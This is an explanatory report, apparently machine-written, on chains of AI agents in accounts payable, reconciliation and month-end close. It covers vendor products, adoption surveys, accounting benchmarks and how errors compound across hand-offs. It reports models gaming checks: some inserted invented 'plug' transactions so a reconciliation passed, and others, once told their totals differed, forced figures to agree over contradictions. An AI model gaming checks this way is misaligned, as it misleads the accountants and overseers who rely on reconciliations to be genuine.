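# Errors, Manipulation and Oversight in Chains of AI Agents for Company Accounting

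## How agents are chained in accounts payable, reconciliation and the close

In accounts payable, a company receives, checks, approves and pays its suppliers' invoices. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity, such as the company's cash account and the bank's statement, and explaining every difference. The financial close is the work at the end of a month, quarter or year to complete and check the books before anyone reports from them. Software makers now sell AI agents for all three. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as an accounting system, email or a file store.

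In a chain of agents, each agent works from the output of the one before. A hand-off is the point where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A chain for supplier invoices can begin with an agent that reads a PDF and end with an agent that writes a paragraph for management about why costs rose. The last agent may never see the PDF, only what the earlier agents recorded, so a mistake near the start can reach the end looking like an ordinary fact.

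### The books the agents write to

Companies keep their books by double entry, recording every transaction in at least two accounts, with debits in some and equal credits in others. Debits increase assets and expenses, and credits increase liabilities and income. Checking that total debits equal total credits catches an entry that is missing one half, but it does not catch a balanced entry in the wrong account.

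The general ledger holds all of the company's accounts and their balances. A subledger holds the detail behind one of those balances. For instance, the payables subledger lists every unpaid invoice by supplier, and its total should equal the accounts payable balance in the general ledger.

An internal control is a procedure that prevents errors or fraud, or detects them in time to correct them. Preventive controls act before an entry or payment goes through, for example by blocking payment of an unapproved invoice. Detective controls, such as bank reconciliations, check for problems afterwards. Segregation of duties is a mostly preventive control under which no single party may hold tasks that would let it both carry out and conceal an error or fraud. Many listed companies also have legal duties relating to their internal controls.

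Take a company that receives an invoice on 1 December for a $120,000 annual software licence running from that day to 30 November. It owes the whole sum at once, but by the end of December it has used only one month of software. Accrual accounting, the method most companies use, charges a cost to the months that benefit from it. December therefore bears one twelfth, $10,000. The other $110,000 is a prepaid expense, an asset that stands for the eleven months of software still to come. Leaving sales tax aside, the entries are these:

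| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The company posts the invoice, 1 December | Prepaid software, $120,000 | Accounts payable, $120,000 |
| The company pays the supplier | Accounts payable, $120,000 | Cash, $120,000 |
| The company closes the month, 31 December | Software expense, $10,000 | Prepaid software, $10,000 |

The company records another $10,000 of expense in each of the next eleven months, regardless of when it paid, and the prepaid balance reaches zero at the end of November.

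### One invoice, seven steps

A full chain from invoice to management report might have seven agents. Companies divide the work differently, and some merge two or three steps, but the inputs and outputs are much the same.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Record that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Email and PDF invoice | Supplier, dates, amounts and line descriptions as separate fields | Inbound document record |
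| Coding | Extracted fields, list of accounts, past invoices | An account and a period for each line | Draft invoice |
| Three-way match | Draft invoice, purchase order, record of receipt | A match, or a list of discrepancies | Invoice status; after posting, the payables subledger and general ledger |
| Payment preparation | Approved invoices, supplier master file | A proposed batch of payments | Payment proposal; after release, the payables subledger and cash account |
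| Bank reconciliation | Bank statement, cash account | Matched items and unexplained differences | Cleared status of each item, plus any correcting entries |
| Accruals and prepaids | Contracts, open orders, prepaid balances | Adjusting journal entries | General ledger |
| Variance commentary | Ledger balances, budget, earlier periods | A written explanation of the differences | Management report |

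For the licence, the extraction agent must capture both the $120,000 and the service period. If its output format has no field for the period, the coding agent must infer it from the word "annual" in the line description, or miss it. The coding agent then assigns the line to prepaid software.

The three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. A software licence involves no physical delivery, so the third document is usually someone's confirmation that staff can use the product. The match checks that the company ordered the product, received it and agreed to the price, but it does not normally check which months the cost should be assigned to.

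The payment agent uses the supplier master file, the company's record of approved suppliers and their bank details, to propose a transfer of $120,000. After the money is sent, the reconciliation agent finds the same amount on the bank statement and matches it to the payment. Another agent handles accruals, which are costs the company has incurred but not yet been invoiced for, and prepaids, which are costs invoiced before the company uses what it bought. This agent moves $10,000 from prepaid software to expense. The commentary agent compares December with November and can then report that software expense rose by $10,000 because a new licence began.

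Vendors also offer products for the later steps. Anthropic's *Finance*, a plugin for its Claude models, prepares accruals and prepaids, compares ledger balances with subledgers and bank records, and breaks variances into their causes. Microsoft's *Reinventing business process with AI* assigns reconciliation to a Microsoft-built agent, but leaves journal entries and the coordination of a close across several systems to custom agents that customers build. A company's chain may therefore combine agents from different makers, in which case nobody outside the company will have tested the whole chain.

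### Scripts, single agents, chains and orchestrators

Automation designs differ mainly in who decides what happens next. In a fixed script, a programmer has decided every step in advance. For example, the script might mark an invoice as matched if its total is within 1% of the order total, and otherwise send it to a clerk. It follows the same rule every time, even when an invoice is odd in a way the programmer did not foresee.

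A single agent with tools chooses its own next step. Microsoft's Payables Agent works this way inside Business Central, its accounting system for smaller firms. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent's steps are not hardcoded, and it moves through pages, selects actions and enters data as a human user would. It can also try to clear a validation error by reading the message on the screen and adjusting its input. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but validation errors are also a small preventive control, and the adjusted input may still be wrong even if the system accepts it.

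In a linear chain, agents run in a fixed order, so the designer knows where every hand-off will be and can put a gate there, a check that must pass before the next step runs. In an orchestrated group, an agent or program called the orchestrator assigns work to other agents and collects their results. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) illustrates the difference with the three-way match. One agent can perform the match under the user's rules. In the orchestrated version, an orchestrator delegates the match to one specialist agent, research into discrepancies to another and correspondence with the supplier to a third, then routes the resolved issue for final approval.

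Orchestrated agents may follow a programmed sequence, or an agent may choose the route between them, and KPMG advises management to ask which is the case. With a programmed sequence, a reviewer can list the hand-offs before the first invoice arrives. If an agent chooses the route, two similar invoices may pass through different steps, and a control on one route does not cover invoices that take another.

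Real products don't always fit these categories. Microsoft's "single agent" passes each PDF to a separate text-recognition service, Azure Document Intelligence, and then reasons over the result, so it also contains a hand-off.

### What the products do, and where a person steps in

Microsoft documents an eleven-step flow for its Payables Agent. A supplier or an employee emails an invoice to a mailbox that the agent monitors. The agent imports each PDF, and a human supervisor reviews the email and attachment. After text recognition, the agent looks for the supplier. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it uses exact matching on government registration numbers, similarity of name and address, and, if exact matching fails, an AI search through past transactions and the supplier list. If the agent cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks.

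The supervisor can tell the agent to create a record for a new supplier from the invoice. The record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because companies usually confirm a supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department. The agent has no approval function for suppliers. For a known supplier, the agent suggests an account for each line and, where a cost belongs to several periods, a deferral template, which is a stored rule for spreading the cost. For the licence, the right template would release $10,000 a month. The supervisor sees the suggestions in a draft, with the agent's reasons beside the fields that need review. Finalising the draft turns it into a purchase invoice.

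Microsoft's documents differ slightly on how much human approval the agent needs. In the FAQ, Microsoft classes creating a supplier and converting a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions that need human approval, and states that the agent never posts an invoice without it. Users can, however, skip the check of incoming email to save time. According to the overview, whether a person reviews the draft depends on the company's settings and the agent's confidence, and Microsoft intends to make some steps in the flow optional over time.

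Microsoft's agent is also not fully "end-to-end". Microsoft lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported, so the three-way match has to happen elsewhere. The agent does have its own user identity, which lets a reviewer distinguish its entries from a clerk's, and it works within permissions that an administrator assigns.

Oracle's product of the same name, Payables Agent, covers more of the process. Oracle says it takes in invoices from email, supplier portals and electronic feeds, matches them to orders and receipts, creates the accounting, applies tax, policy and fraud checks, and routes each invoice for approval or payment. A separate Oracle Payments Agent handles the final steps of payment. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes the aim as near-touchless processing. By default, the invoice screen shows staff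 only the invoices that need attention. A person can cancel a flagged invoice, correct it, or release it as a false alarm.

Microsoft's stated rule is that a person approves every invoice before posting. Oracle's design has people concentrate on exceptions, and the company's approval rules determine whether anyone opens an unflagged invoice. An invoice that is wrong but looks normal is harder to catch under Oracle's design, because the check that should flag it has already failed to do so.

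Microsoft's *Account reconciliation* describes a product that compares the general ledger with the payables, receivables, tax and bank subledgers. An optional agent suggests how to resolve the exceptions. In the preview version, when two amounts on a voucher differ, the agent might recommend a new journal entry. The user can accept that recommendation, reverse the transaction, link it to another or accept the difference unchanged, and can undo the choice later.

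A wider version may leave the accountant less to do. AlfaPeople's *Month-End Closing in Minutes with the Account Reconciliation Agent* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft partner, describes an agent that classifies exceptions on its own, writes a rationale, and lets users approve matches and generate journal entries in batches. AlfaPeople expected general release to begin in September 2026. It says batch work cuts half a day's work to two hours, which also means a person spends less time on each item.

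Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* includes templates for a month-end closer, which runs the close checklist, prepares journal entries and produces reports, and for a general ledger reconciler. In each template, a main agent can call subagents, which are other Claude models that handle specific sub-tasks, and the agents can run unattended on a nightly schedule. Anthropic says users approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it, but firms can adapt the approval flows, so each firm must decide whether a person approves each journal entry or only the finished report.

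These descriptions all come from the agents' makers or a partner, and they describe how the agents are meant to work. Microsoft says it tested its Payables Agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios, but it doesn't give an error rate with that claim.

### How many companies use them

The best 2026 adoption figure for large companies comes from Basware's *From Experimentation to Execution*, which reports that 67% of finance teams already run AI in accounts payable. It draws on a first-quarter survey by the research firm Forrester of 231 respondents at enterprises in the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Germany. Basware, which sells invoice software, paid for the survey.

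In June, the Institute of Financial Operations & Leadership (IFOL), a professional body, reported a much lower figure, with 19% of organisations using AI in accounts payable. It also found that 77% still entered invoices into their accounting systems by hand. IFOL (2026) also reached 67%, but only by counting organisations that were piloting or exploring AI along with those using it. This survey also had a commercial sponsor, which SAP Concur's *IFOL Report* identifies as SAP Concur itself, a seller of expense and invoice software.

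Company size probably explains part of the gap, since Forrester's respondents all worked at enterprises. An older survey by Gartner (2025) is closer to the low figure. It found that 59% of 183 finance leaders used AI in their function and that 37% of those users applied it to payables, or about 22% of the whole sample. A fair guess is that one in five companies overall, and two in three large ones, use AI in payables.

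None of these surveys measures the use of agents or chains of agents. All three count a company as an adopter even if it uses AI only to read amounts off a PDF. The closest figure for agents comes from Deloitte's *Optimizing costs, maximizing AI investments and developing talent*, a 2025 survey in which 63% of finance leaders had fully deployed AI and 14% had fully integrated AI agents. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026) reports that 55% of the 1,434 respondents to Deloitte's next survey required some human oversight before they would be comfortable deploying agents in finance.

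## How often agents err on accounting tasks and how errors accumulate

The amount of oversight a chain of agents needs depends first on how often each agent gets its step wrong. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Leading models do well on the short accounting tasks in these benchmarks and poorly on the long ones.

### Single tasks

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on month-end work at ten invented companies. Most of the team works at Mercor, which hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI, and the rest work at Ramp, which sells finance software. Accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the 160 tasks. Each task is a short request like one a manager might send, with no method and usually no file names. The agent has to find the relevant files itself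 (7.5 on average) and report an answer. The experts also wrote a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria. Another model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human experts on 97% of criteria.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4% of criteria met. The top three models scored as follows on the four types of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
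|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Data entry | 26 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Variance analysis | 28 | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% |

Every model scored lowest on schedules and accruals, such as spreading the $120,000 software licence over its twelve months, though one model scored equally low on data entry.

Because these scores include partial credit, they are higher than the share of tasks completed without error. A journal entry with the right account but the wrong amount can earn half marks on a benchmark, yet the entry is still wrong. On a single attempt, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 9.5% of tasks.

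However, the benchmark is much harder than ordinary bookkeeping. Experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, and leading models scored so well on the full pool that Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest companies. A competent accountant can still do the remaining tasks. Independent experts who were new to them redid 20 using only the prompt and files, and matched the reference answer on 19. The sample is small, and the exercise was meant to find faulty tasks rather than measure people, but 19 in 20 is still far above the agents' rate of roughly 1 in 10.

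In a sample of 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models, reasoning mistakes were the main cause in 59% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, released $15,000 of a restricted donation because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. In seven cases, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. The top models seldom failed because they lacked the right file, and none of the sampled failures came from misusing a tool.

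One task from the public sample involves a law firm that pays some costs on its clients' behalf and should record them as an asset. The firm had instead booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's detailed record of client advances with the matching ledger account, found zero in both, and reported that they agreed, although the $23,500 was missing from both. The model never opened the addendum that determined how to treat the fees. In a chain, the next agent would have received a completed reconciliation with no sign of the error.

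Results on short tasks look very different. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), from the accounting software company DualEntry, covers 101 of them, such as writing the journal entry for one month of a $12,000 annual insurance premium. In its October round, two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon, had the highest pass rate, 91.1%. The pass rule is fairly generous. A model has to succeed in two of three runs, and on most tasks a score of 0.8 out of 1 counts as success, so a passed entry can still contain a mistake. Gemini 4 Argon passed 86.1% of the tasks in all three runs.

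### Right once or right every time

Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of tasks fully right at least once, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of tasks fully right all eight times, at 2.6%.

"Once in eight" measures whether a model can do the task at all. A company can use that ability only if a person or program can pick the correct answer out of the eight, and real bookkeeping has no answer key. "Eight in eight" is closer to what a finance department needs, because the same accrual recurs every month and has to be right every time. The two figures can differ greatly even for a good agent. An agent that is right nine times in ten on every task is virtually certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it gets all eight right on only 43% of tasks (0.9⁸).

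Failures tend to repeat on the same tasks. If Claude Fable 5 had the same 9.5% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 55% of them at least once in eight attempts, and practically none all eight times. Instead, it solved 20.1% at least once and 1.9% every time. It nearly always gets a few tasks right and nearly always gets many more wrong, so running a failed task again helps less than the 9.5% average would suggest. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model fully succeeded in any run.

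Scores have risen since July. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5% of criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The 15-point rise in the top score probably reflects some real progress, but it is not a reliable measure of it, because Mercor has also cut the test from 160 tasks to 100 and now averages four attempts instead of three. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully solve only a small share of tasks on the first try.

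### Documents that contradict each other

An agent near the start of a chain has to turn documents into journal entries, and sometimes the documents conflict. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this work. A program generated 710 sets of documents, using the researchers' rules for how invoices, bank statements, contracts and tax notices arise in eight industries. The program also kept a ledger, which provides the correct entries and balances. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, produce a balance sheet and report any contradiction between documents.

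On the 480 sets without a contradiction, GPT-5 did best, producing an exactly correct balance sheet for about 46%. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 24%. But when the researchers ran Gemini's journal entries through their own ledger program, 55% of the balance sheets were correct. The model had often written correct entries and then added them up wrongly. In a company, the accounting system does the adding, so 55% is the better guide to what would end up in the books.

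That average includes a steep decline in accuracy as tasks got harder. With 8 to 12 documents and simple transactions, Gemini 3 Flash reported about nine in ten balance sheets correctly. With 25 to 35 documents and several advanced topics at once, it got almost none right. In a smaller set of tests, 52% of its entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, which would send a reviewer to the wrong invoice.

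The other 230 sets each contained a deliberate contradiction, from a list of 23 types. The correct response was to name the contradiction and refuse to produce a balance sheet. Across the six models, 80% of attempts flagged that something was wrong and 72% also identified what it was. The rates for individual types varied widely:

| Contradiction | Flagged and correctly named |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with its transactions | 98% |
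| Two banks show different amounts for one transfer | 97% |
| A payment notice divides cash among invoices in a way that cannot reconcile | 85% |
| Two incompatible documents share a reference number | 68% |
| An invoice's subtotal, tax and total do not add up | 60% |
| An invoice follows the tax rules of the wrong jurisdiction | 37% |
| A claim for recoverable tax lacks support | 23% |

The 60% for invoice totals is surprisingly low, since a few lines of code could catch every error by checking that the subtotal plus tax equals the total. Detecting the tax contradictions is harder to automate, because someone has to know which rule applies.

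The models in *FinBalance* are now old, and five of the six ran with extended reasoning switched off, so current models would probably score higher. But the clean text, with no bad scans or missing pages, makes the test easier, and so does the required output field for contradictions, which reminds the model to look for them. An agent told only to post invoices doesn't get that reminder.

### Multiplying the steps

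These benchmarks score one task at a time. Getting from there to a chain takes some arithmetic and an assumption.

Call the probability that step *i* introduces an error *eᵢ*. Assume that errors at different steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that an item comes through all *n* steps clean is then

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ), or ∏(1 − eᵢ) for short.

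In the seven-step chain for the software licence, the first six steps run from extraction to accruals, and the seventh writes commentary on the ledger as a whole. If each of the six errs on 2% of invoices, 0.98⁶ = 88.6% come through clean and 11.4% contain at least one error. For a company with 20,000 invoices, that is about 2,280 faulty ones. Other error rates give:

| Error rate at each of six steps | Invoices with at least one error | Number out of 20,000 |
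|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0% | about 590 |
| 1% | 5.9% | about 1,170 |
| 2% | 11.4% | about 2,280 |
| 5% | 26.5% | about 5,300 |

The 2% error rate is an illustrative assumption. It is low by benchmark standards, since the best models fail about 9% of DualEntry's short tasks. But benchmark designers choose tasks that separate good models from bad ones, whereas much of accounts payable consists of routine invoices from regular suppliers. A rate between 0.5% and 5% seems plausible for a mix of invoices, but a company would have to measure its own rate to get a more precise figure.

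By the same formula, each of the six steps could err on at most 0.17% of invoices, or about one in 600, if a company wanted to keep faulty invoices to 1% of the total. The company would need to test each step on thousands of invoices to know whether the step meets that standard.

### Where to put the checks

So far the chain has no checks. *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems* (Cushing, 1973) showed how to add them to this kind of calculation. It applied reliability theory, which engineers use to estimate how often a system of imperfect parts will work. The paper treats each check, or control, as another imperfect part that can miss an error or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The person who responds to an alarm can also fail to fix a real error or spoil a correct entry.

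In slightly simplified notation, let *p* be the probability that an entry is right before the check. Let *d* be the probability that the check detects an error if there is one, and *c* the probability that someone then corrects it. Let *f* be the probability of a false alarm on a correct entry, and *h* the probability that the response to a false alarm does harm. After the check, the entry is right with probability

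p(1 − f·h) + (1 − p)·d·c.

Suppose an entry is right 98% of the time and the check catches and fixes 80% of errors (*d·c* = 0.8). If false alarms do no harm, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. Now suppose the check also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct entries, and one in ten of the responses to those alarms makes the entry wrong. The error rate after the check is then about 0.9%, and the checking process introduced more than half of the remaining errors.

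The same arithmetic applies to the choice between one check at the end of the chain and a check after each step. Take the six steps at 2% again, and let every check catch and fix 80% of what is wrong, with false alarms on 5% of correct items but no harm from them:

| For 20,000 invoices | One check at the end | Six checks, one after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices still wrong | 2.3%, about 460 | 2.4%, about 480 |
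| Real errors flagged | about 1,830 faulty invoices | about 1,920 separate errors |
| False alarms | about 890 | about 5,880 |

The single check does as well as the six. It even comes out slightly ahead, because some invoices contain two errors: the end check is assumed to put the whole invoice right once it catches it, while the step checks have to catch each error separately. The six checks also produce far more false alarms, about three for every real error. (A narrow check on one step may well raise fewer false alarms than a broad check at the end, which would shrink that difference.)

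Early checks therefore need some justification beyond the number of errors they catch. In the licence chain, the payment leaves before the bank reconciliation and the accruals, so a check at the end can correct the books but cannot stop money going to the wrong account. The end check may also catch fewer than 80% of errors, because errors can become harder to detect as they move along the chain. If it caught only half of the faulty invoices, 5.7% of all invoices would remain wrong, more than twice as many as with six step checks that each catch 80% of errors.

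Step checks would also catch many more errors if each one re-examined all the earlier work. An extraction error would then go through six checks, a coding error five, and so on. If each check had an independent 80% chance of catching each remaining error, only about 0.5% of invoices, roughly 100, would end up wrong. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, however, each additional check adds little.

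The best arrangement of controls depends on the company's costs and error rates. *An Application of Reliability Engineering Concepts*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Illinois, presents a model for finding alternative designs that vary the number and location of controls. The same approach is sensible for a chain of agents, provided the company has measured the probabilities it enters into the model.

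### When errors are not independent

For given error rates, the product formula gives a share of faulty invoices close to the worst case, and the true share is probably lower. With six steps at 2% each, the share can be anywhere from 2%, if all six steps fail on the same invoices, to 12%, if no invoice has more than one error. The formula, which assumes independent errors, gives 11.4%. In practice, difficult invoices probably cause trouble at several steps. For example, a contract with unusual terms is hard both to code and to accrue. The repeated failures on APEX-Accounting also suggest that errors cluster, although they involve one model repeating one task and not different agents at successive steps.

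But the error rates may be wrong if the company measured them by testing each agent on clean inputs, because an agent can fail more often when an earlier one has made a mistake. In the licence example, a coding agent might err on 2% of invoices when it receives the service period, and on far more when the extraction agent has left that field blank. These extra errors don't raise the number of faulty invoices, since those invoices were already faulty, but they add to the mistakes on each one and make it more expensive to repair. The formula also ignores that some later steps will correct earlier mistakes.

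Mistakes can cluster across invoices as well as across steps. An agent that misunderstands how to treat a particular supplier's annual fee may repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier, and an unannounced change in the supplier's invoice layout could affect hundreds of invoices in a day. If errors were independent, a company with 20,000 invoices and an 11.4% error rate would nearly always find between 2,190 and 2,370 faulty ones. With clustering, the long-run average might be the same, but an individual month could be much better or much worse. A reviewer who examines 50 invoices at random may also miss a problem that affects every invoice from one small supplier.

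### Errors that stay in the file

Invoices leave the chain after agents process them, but agents return to the same ledgers, schedules and workpapers every month, so a mistake can remain in a file while agents add new ones.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measure this damage without an answer key. They ask a model to change a document, then ask it to reverse the change in a fresh session. A model that makes no errors returns the original. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, applies this method to real documents from 52 fields, including accounting. One document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one round trip, the model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into a single file in date order. Other tasks convert the amounts to euros or put the ledger into another file format.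 After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program compares the content of the final document with the original, ignoring differences in layout.

The best three of the 19 models in the April 2026 study preserved the following shares of the content, averaged over all fields:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
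| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

On average these three lost about 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from large losses, meaning single round trips that took 10 points or more off the score. Between these losses, documents often came back almost perfect. A controller who finds nothing wrong in the first few updates of a file therefore has little evidence that the twentieth will be accurate.

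Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a ledger therefore becomes a less useful check as models improve, because altering an entry doesn't change the count. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations, and all three are common in accounting. Longer documents also fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 60% of documents ten times as long. The decline slowed over longer runs but did not stop, and GPT 5.4 was down to 59% after 100 edits.

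Accounting systems prevent some of this. An agent that enters invoices through a system such as Business Central adds records one at a time instead of rewriting the whole ledger with each change. The results apply more directly to spreadsheets kept outside the system, such as accrual schedules, reconciliation workpapers and budgets. An agent that updates a prepaid schedule every month reaches its twentieth edit in under two years. But most monthly updates disrupt the file less than splitting and re-merging it does, so 25% is probably too high an estimate of the loss they cause.

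Errors in an accounting system accumulate through the balances. December's closing balances are January's opening balances, so a mistake that nobody finds in December is already in the books when the January close begins. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, examined this with a benchmark called AccountingBench. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that the models had to close the books, one of the most basic jobs in accounting. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* adds that they worked on a year of a real business's finances and that their results were compared with a human accountant's. The better models stayed close to the accountant's figures in the early months but drifted away from them as uncorrected mistakes carried forward.

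When the ledger and the bank records disagreed, some models also used unrelated or invented transactions to fill the gap, which made the reconciliation check pass. Accountants call such an entry a plug. A check that only tests whether the difference is zero will pass with either a plug or a genuine correction. To catch a plug, a reviewer has to ask for the document behind each reconciling entry.

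AccountingBench covered one company and models that are well over a year old, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents. Checks designed around a zero difference remain tempting but can miss errors. The law-firm reconciliation in APEX-Accounting also ended at zero, without a plug entry, while an error remained in the books.

### What scaffolding and newer models change

Benchmark scores measure a model together with its scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools, returns their results and determines when it must stop. Companies can improve the scaffolding without waiting for a better model, so it matters how much better scaffolding helps.

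General-purpose scaffolding has helped little so far. Benchek and colleagues compared a plain loop with a more elaborate version modelled on Ramp's own, which validates tool inputs, blocks repeated calls and lets an agent start subagents. Across eight models, the average gain was 1.2 points, and only Grok 4.5 had a statistically clear gain (7.5 points). Claude Fable 5 started almost five subagents per task and scored slightly lower than without them. These results fit the pattern of failures, because validating tool inputs doesn't help when a model has misjudged, for example, what a donor agreed to.

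When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models in DELEGATE-52 tools to read and write files and run code, the documents lost an average of 6 points more after 20 edits than without the tools. For GPT 5.4, the extra loss was only 3 points. In a later clarification from Microsoft, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Laban and colleagues, who work there, describe the benchmark as a stress test with simplified scaffolding. They argue that commercial products can limit the damage with verification loops and tools built for a particular field. That is reasonable, but they give no measurements of how well such products do this.

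Scaffolding built for accounting can make models much more accurate. In one *FinBalance* experiment, Tumpati and colleagues ran each model's journal entries through their ledger program, told the model where its balance sheet differed from its own entries, and allowed one revision. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested, even though the feedback showed only that the model's figures were inconsistent and didn't give the right answer. On a subset of cases where Gemini 3 Flash had written good entries but added them up wrongly, one revision fixed 84%, compared with 29% for choosing the best of three fresh attempts.

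With the feedback, all three models became worse at reporting contradictions between documents. The drop was 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which could be chance, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling a model that two totals differ pushes it towards making them agree, even when the documents cannot be reconciled. A chain should therefore check for contradictions before asking an agent to remove differences, and should keep the agent's first answer on record.

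Scores also depend on how much an agent can spend. When Benchek and colleagues capped spending at $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of criteria. With a $50 cap, it met 55.2% and spent $32 per task on average. Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 47.2% to about 52%, spending about $5 per task at the higher cap. A company that chooses the top model on a leaderboard but runs it on a tight budget may get much worse results than the published score.

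Newer models should lower many of these error rates. In DELEGATE-52, OpenAI's score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, and OpenAI has released several more models since. But a newer version is not better at everything. On DualEntry's short tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, below the 85.1% of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, though the difference is four tasks out of 101 and may be chance. Still, when a company replaces the model behind one agent, it won't know whether that step's error rate has risen or fallen until it tests the step again.

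## How a wrong figure changes at each hand-off

The arithmetic so far considered only whether an invoice contains a mistake. Mistakes also change form along a chain, because each agent turns its input into something else. A wrong date can become a wrong account and, a few steps later, an unqualified false statement in a management report. Each change affects which checks can still find the mistake.

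### One wrong date on the licence invoice

Suppose the invoice for the $120,000 software licence has two date ranges on it. Near the top is a billing period, 1 to 31 December. The licence term, 1 December to 30 November, is in the line description. The extraction agent records the billing period as the service period and gets every other field right. The chain then produces the following:

| Step | Output after the misreading | Correct output |
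|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Service period: 1 to 31 December | Service period: 1 December to 30 November |
| Coding | Software expense, $120,000 | Prepaid software, $120,000 |
| Three-way match | Match | Match |
| Payment preparation | Transfer of $120,000 | Transfer of $120,000 |
| Bank reconciliation | No difference | No difference |
| Accruals and prepaids | No entry for the licence | Move $10,000 from prepaid software to expense |
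| Variance commentary | Software expense rose by $120,000 because a new licence began | Software expense rose by $10,000 because a new licence began |

Only the extraction agent misread anything. The coding agent applied the right rule to the dates it received, since a service that lasts one month belongs in that month's expenses. It might have noticed the word "annual" in the line description, but it used the date field. The accruals agent then searched the prepaid account for costs to release and didn't find the licence, because it had already been recorded as an expense.

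The three-way match passes because the order, the receipt and the price are all correct, and the bank reconciliation passes because the payment is correct. Only the account charged is wrong, so total debits still equal total credits. Even a comparison of the prepaid schedule with the prepaid account would pass, because the licence is missing from both, much like the lawyers' fees in the APEX-Accounting example.

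The effect on profit before tax is as follows:

| Period | Expense recorded | Correct expense | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | $120,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 too low |
| Each month from January to November | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 too high |
| All twelve months | $120,000 | $120,000 | Correct in total |

If the company's financial year ends on 31 December, it reports $110,000 too little profit for that year and $110,000 too much for the next. Its December balance sheet also omits a $110,000 asset. If the year ends on 30 November, the annual accounts are correct and only the monthly ones are wrong.

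Finding the mistake takes more work at each step. Right after extraction, a checker needs only the PDF. By the accruals step, someone has to compare the prepaid schedule with a list of the company's contracts, which is done less often than comparing it with the ledger. The mistake becomes easier to notice in the commentary, where a $120,000 jump in one month stands out. But the commentary also gives a reason for the jump, and a controller who accepts that reason won't open the invoice. In a company that spends $5 million a month on software, the jump may be too small for anyone to ask about.

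### Planted errors in a four-agent chain

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this kind of change in financial reports produced by a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes growth rates and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text.

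The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real US filings with answers from experts. A program planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, two or three per question, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar give the example of Boeing's cost of goods sold being changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

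Two detectors checked the text after each stage. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which had no access to the correct answers and had to judge the text by what looked suspicious. The other was a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

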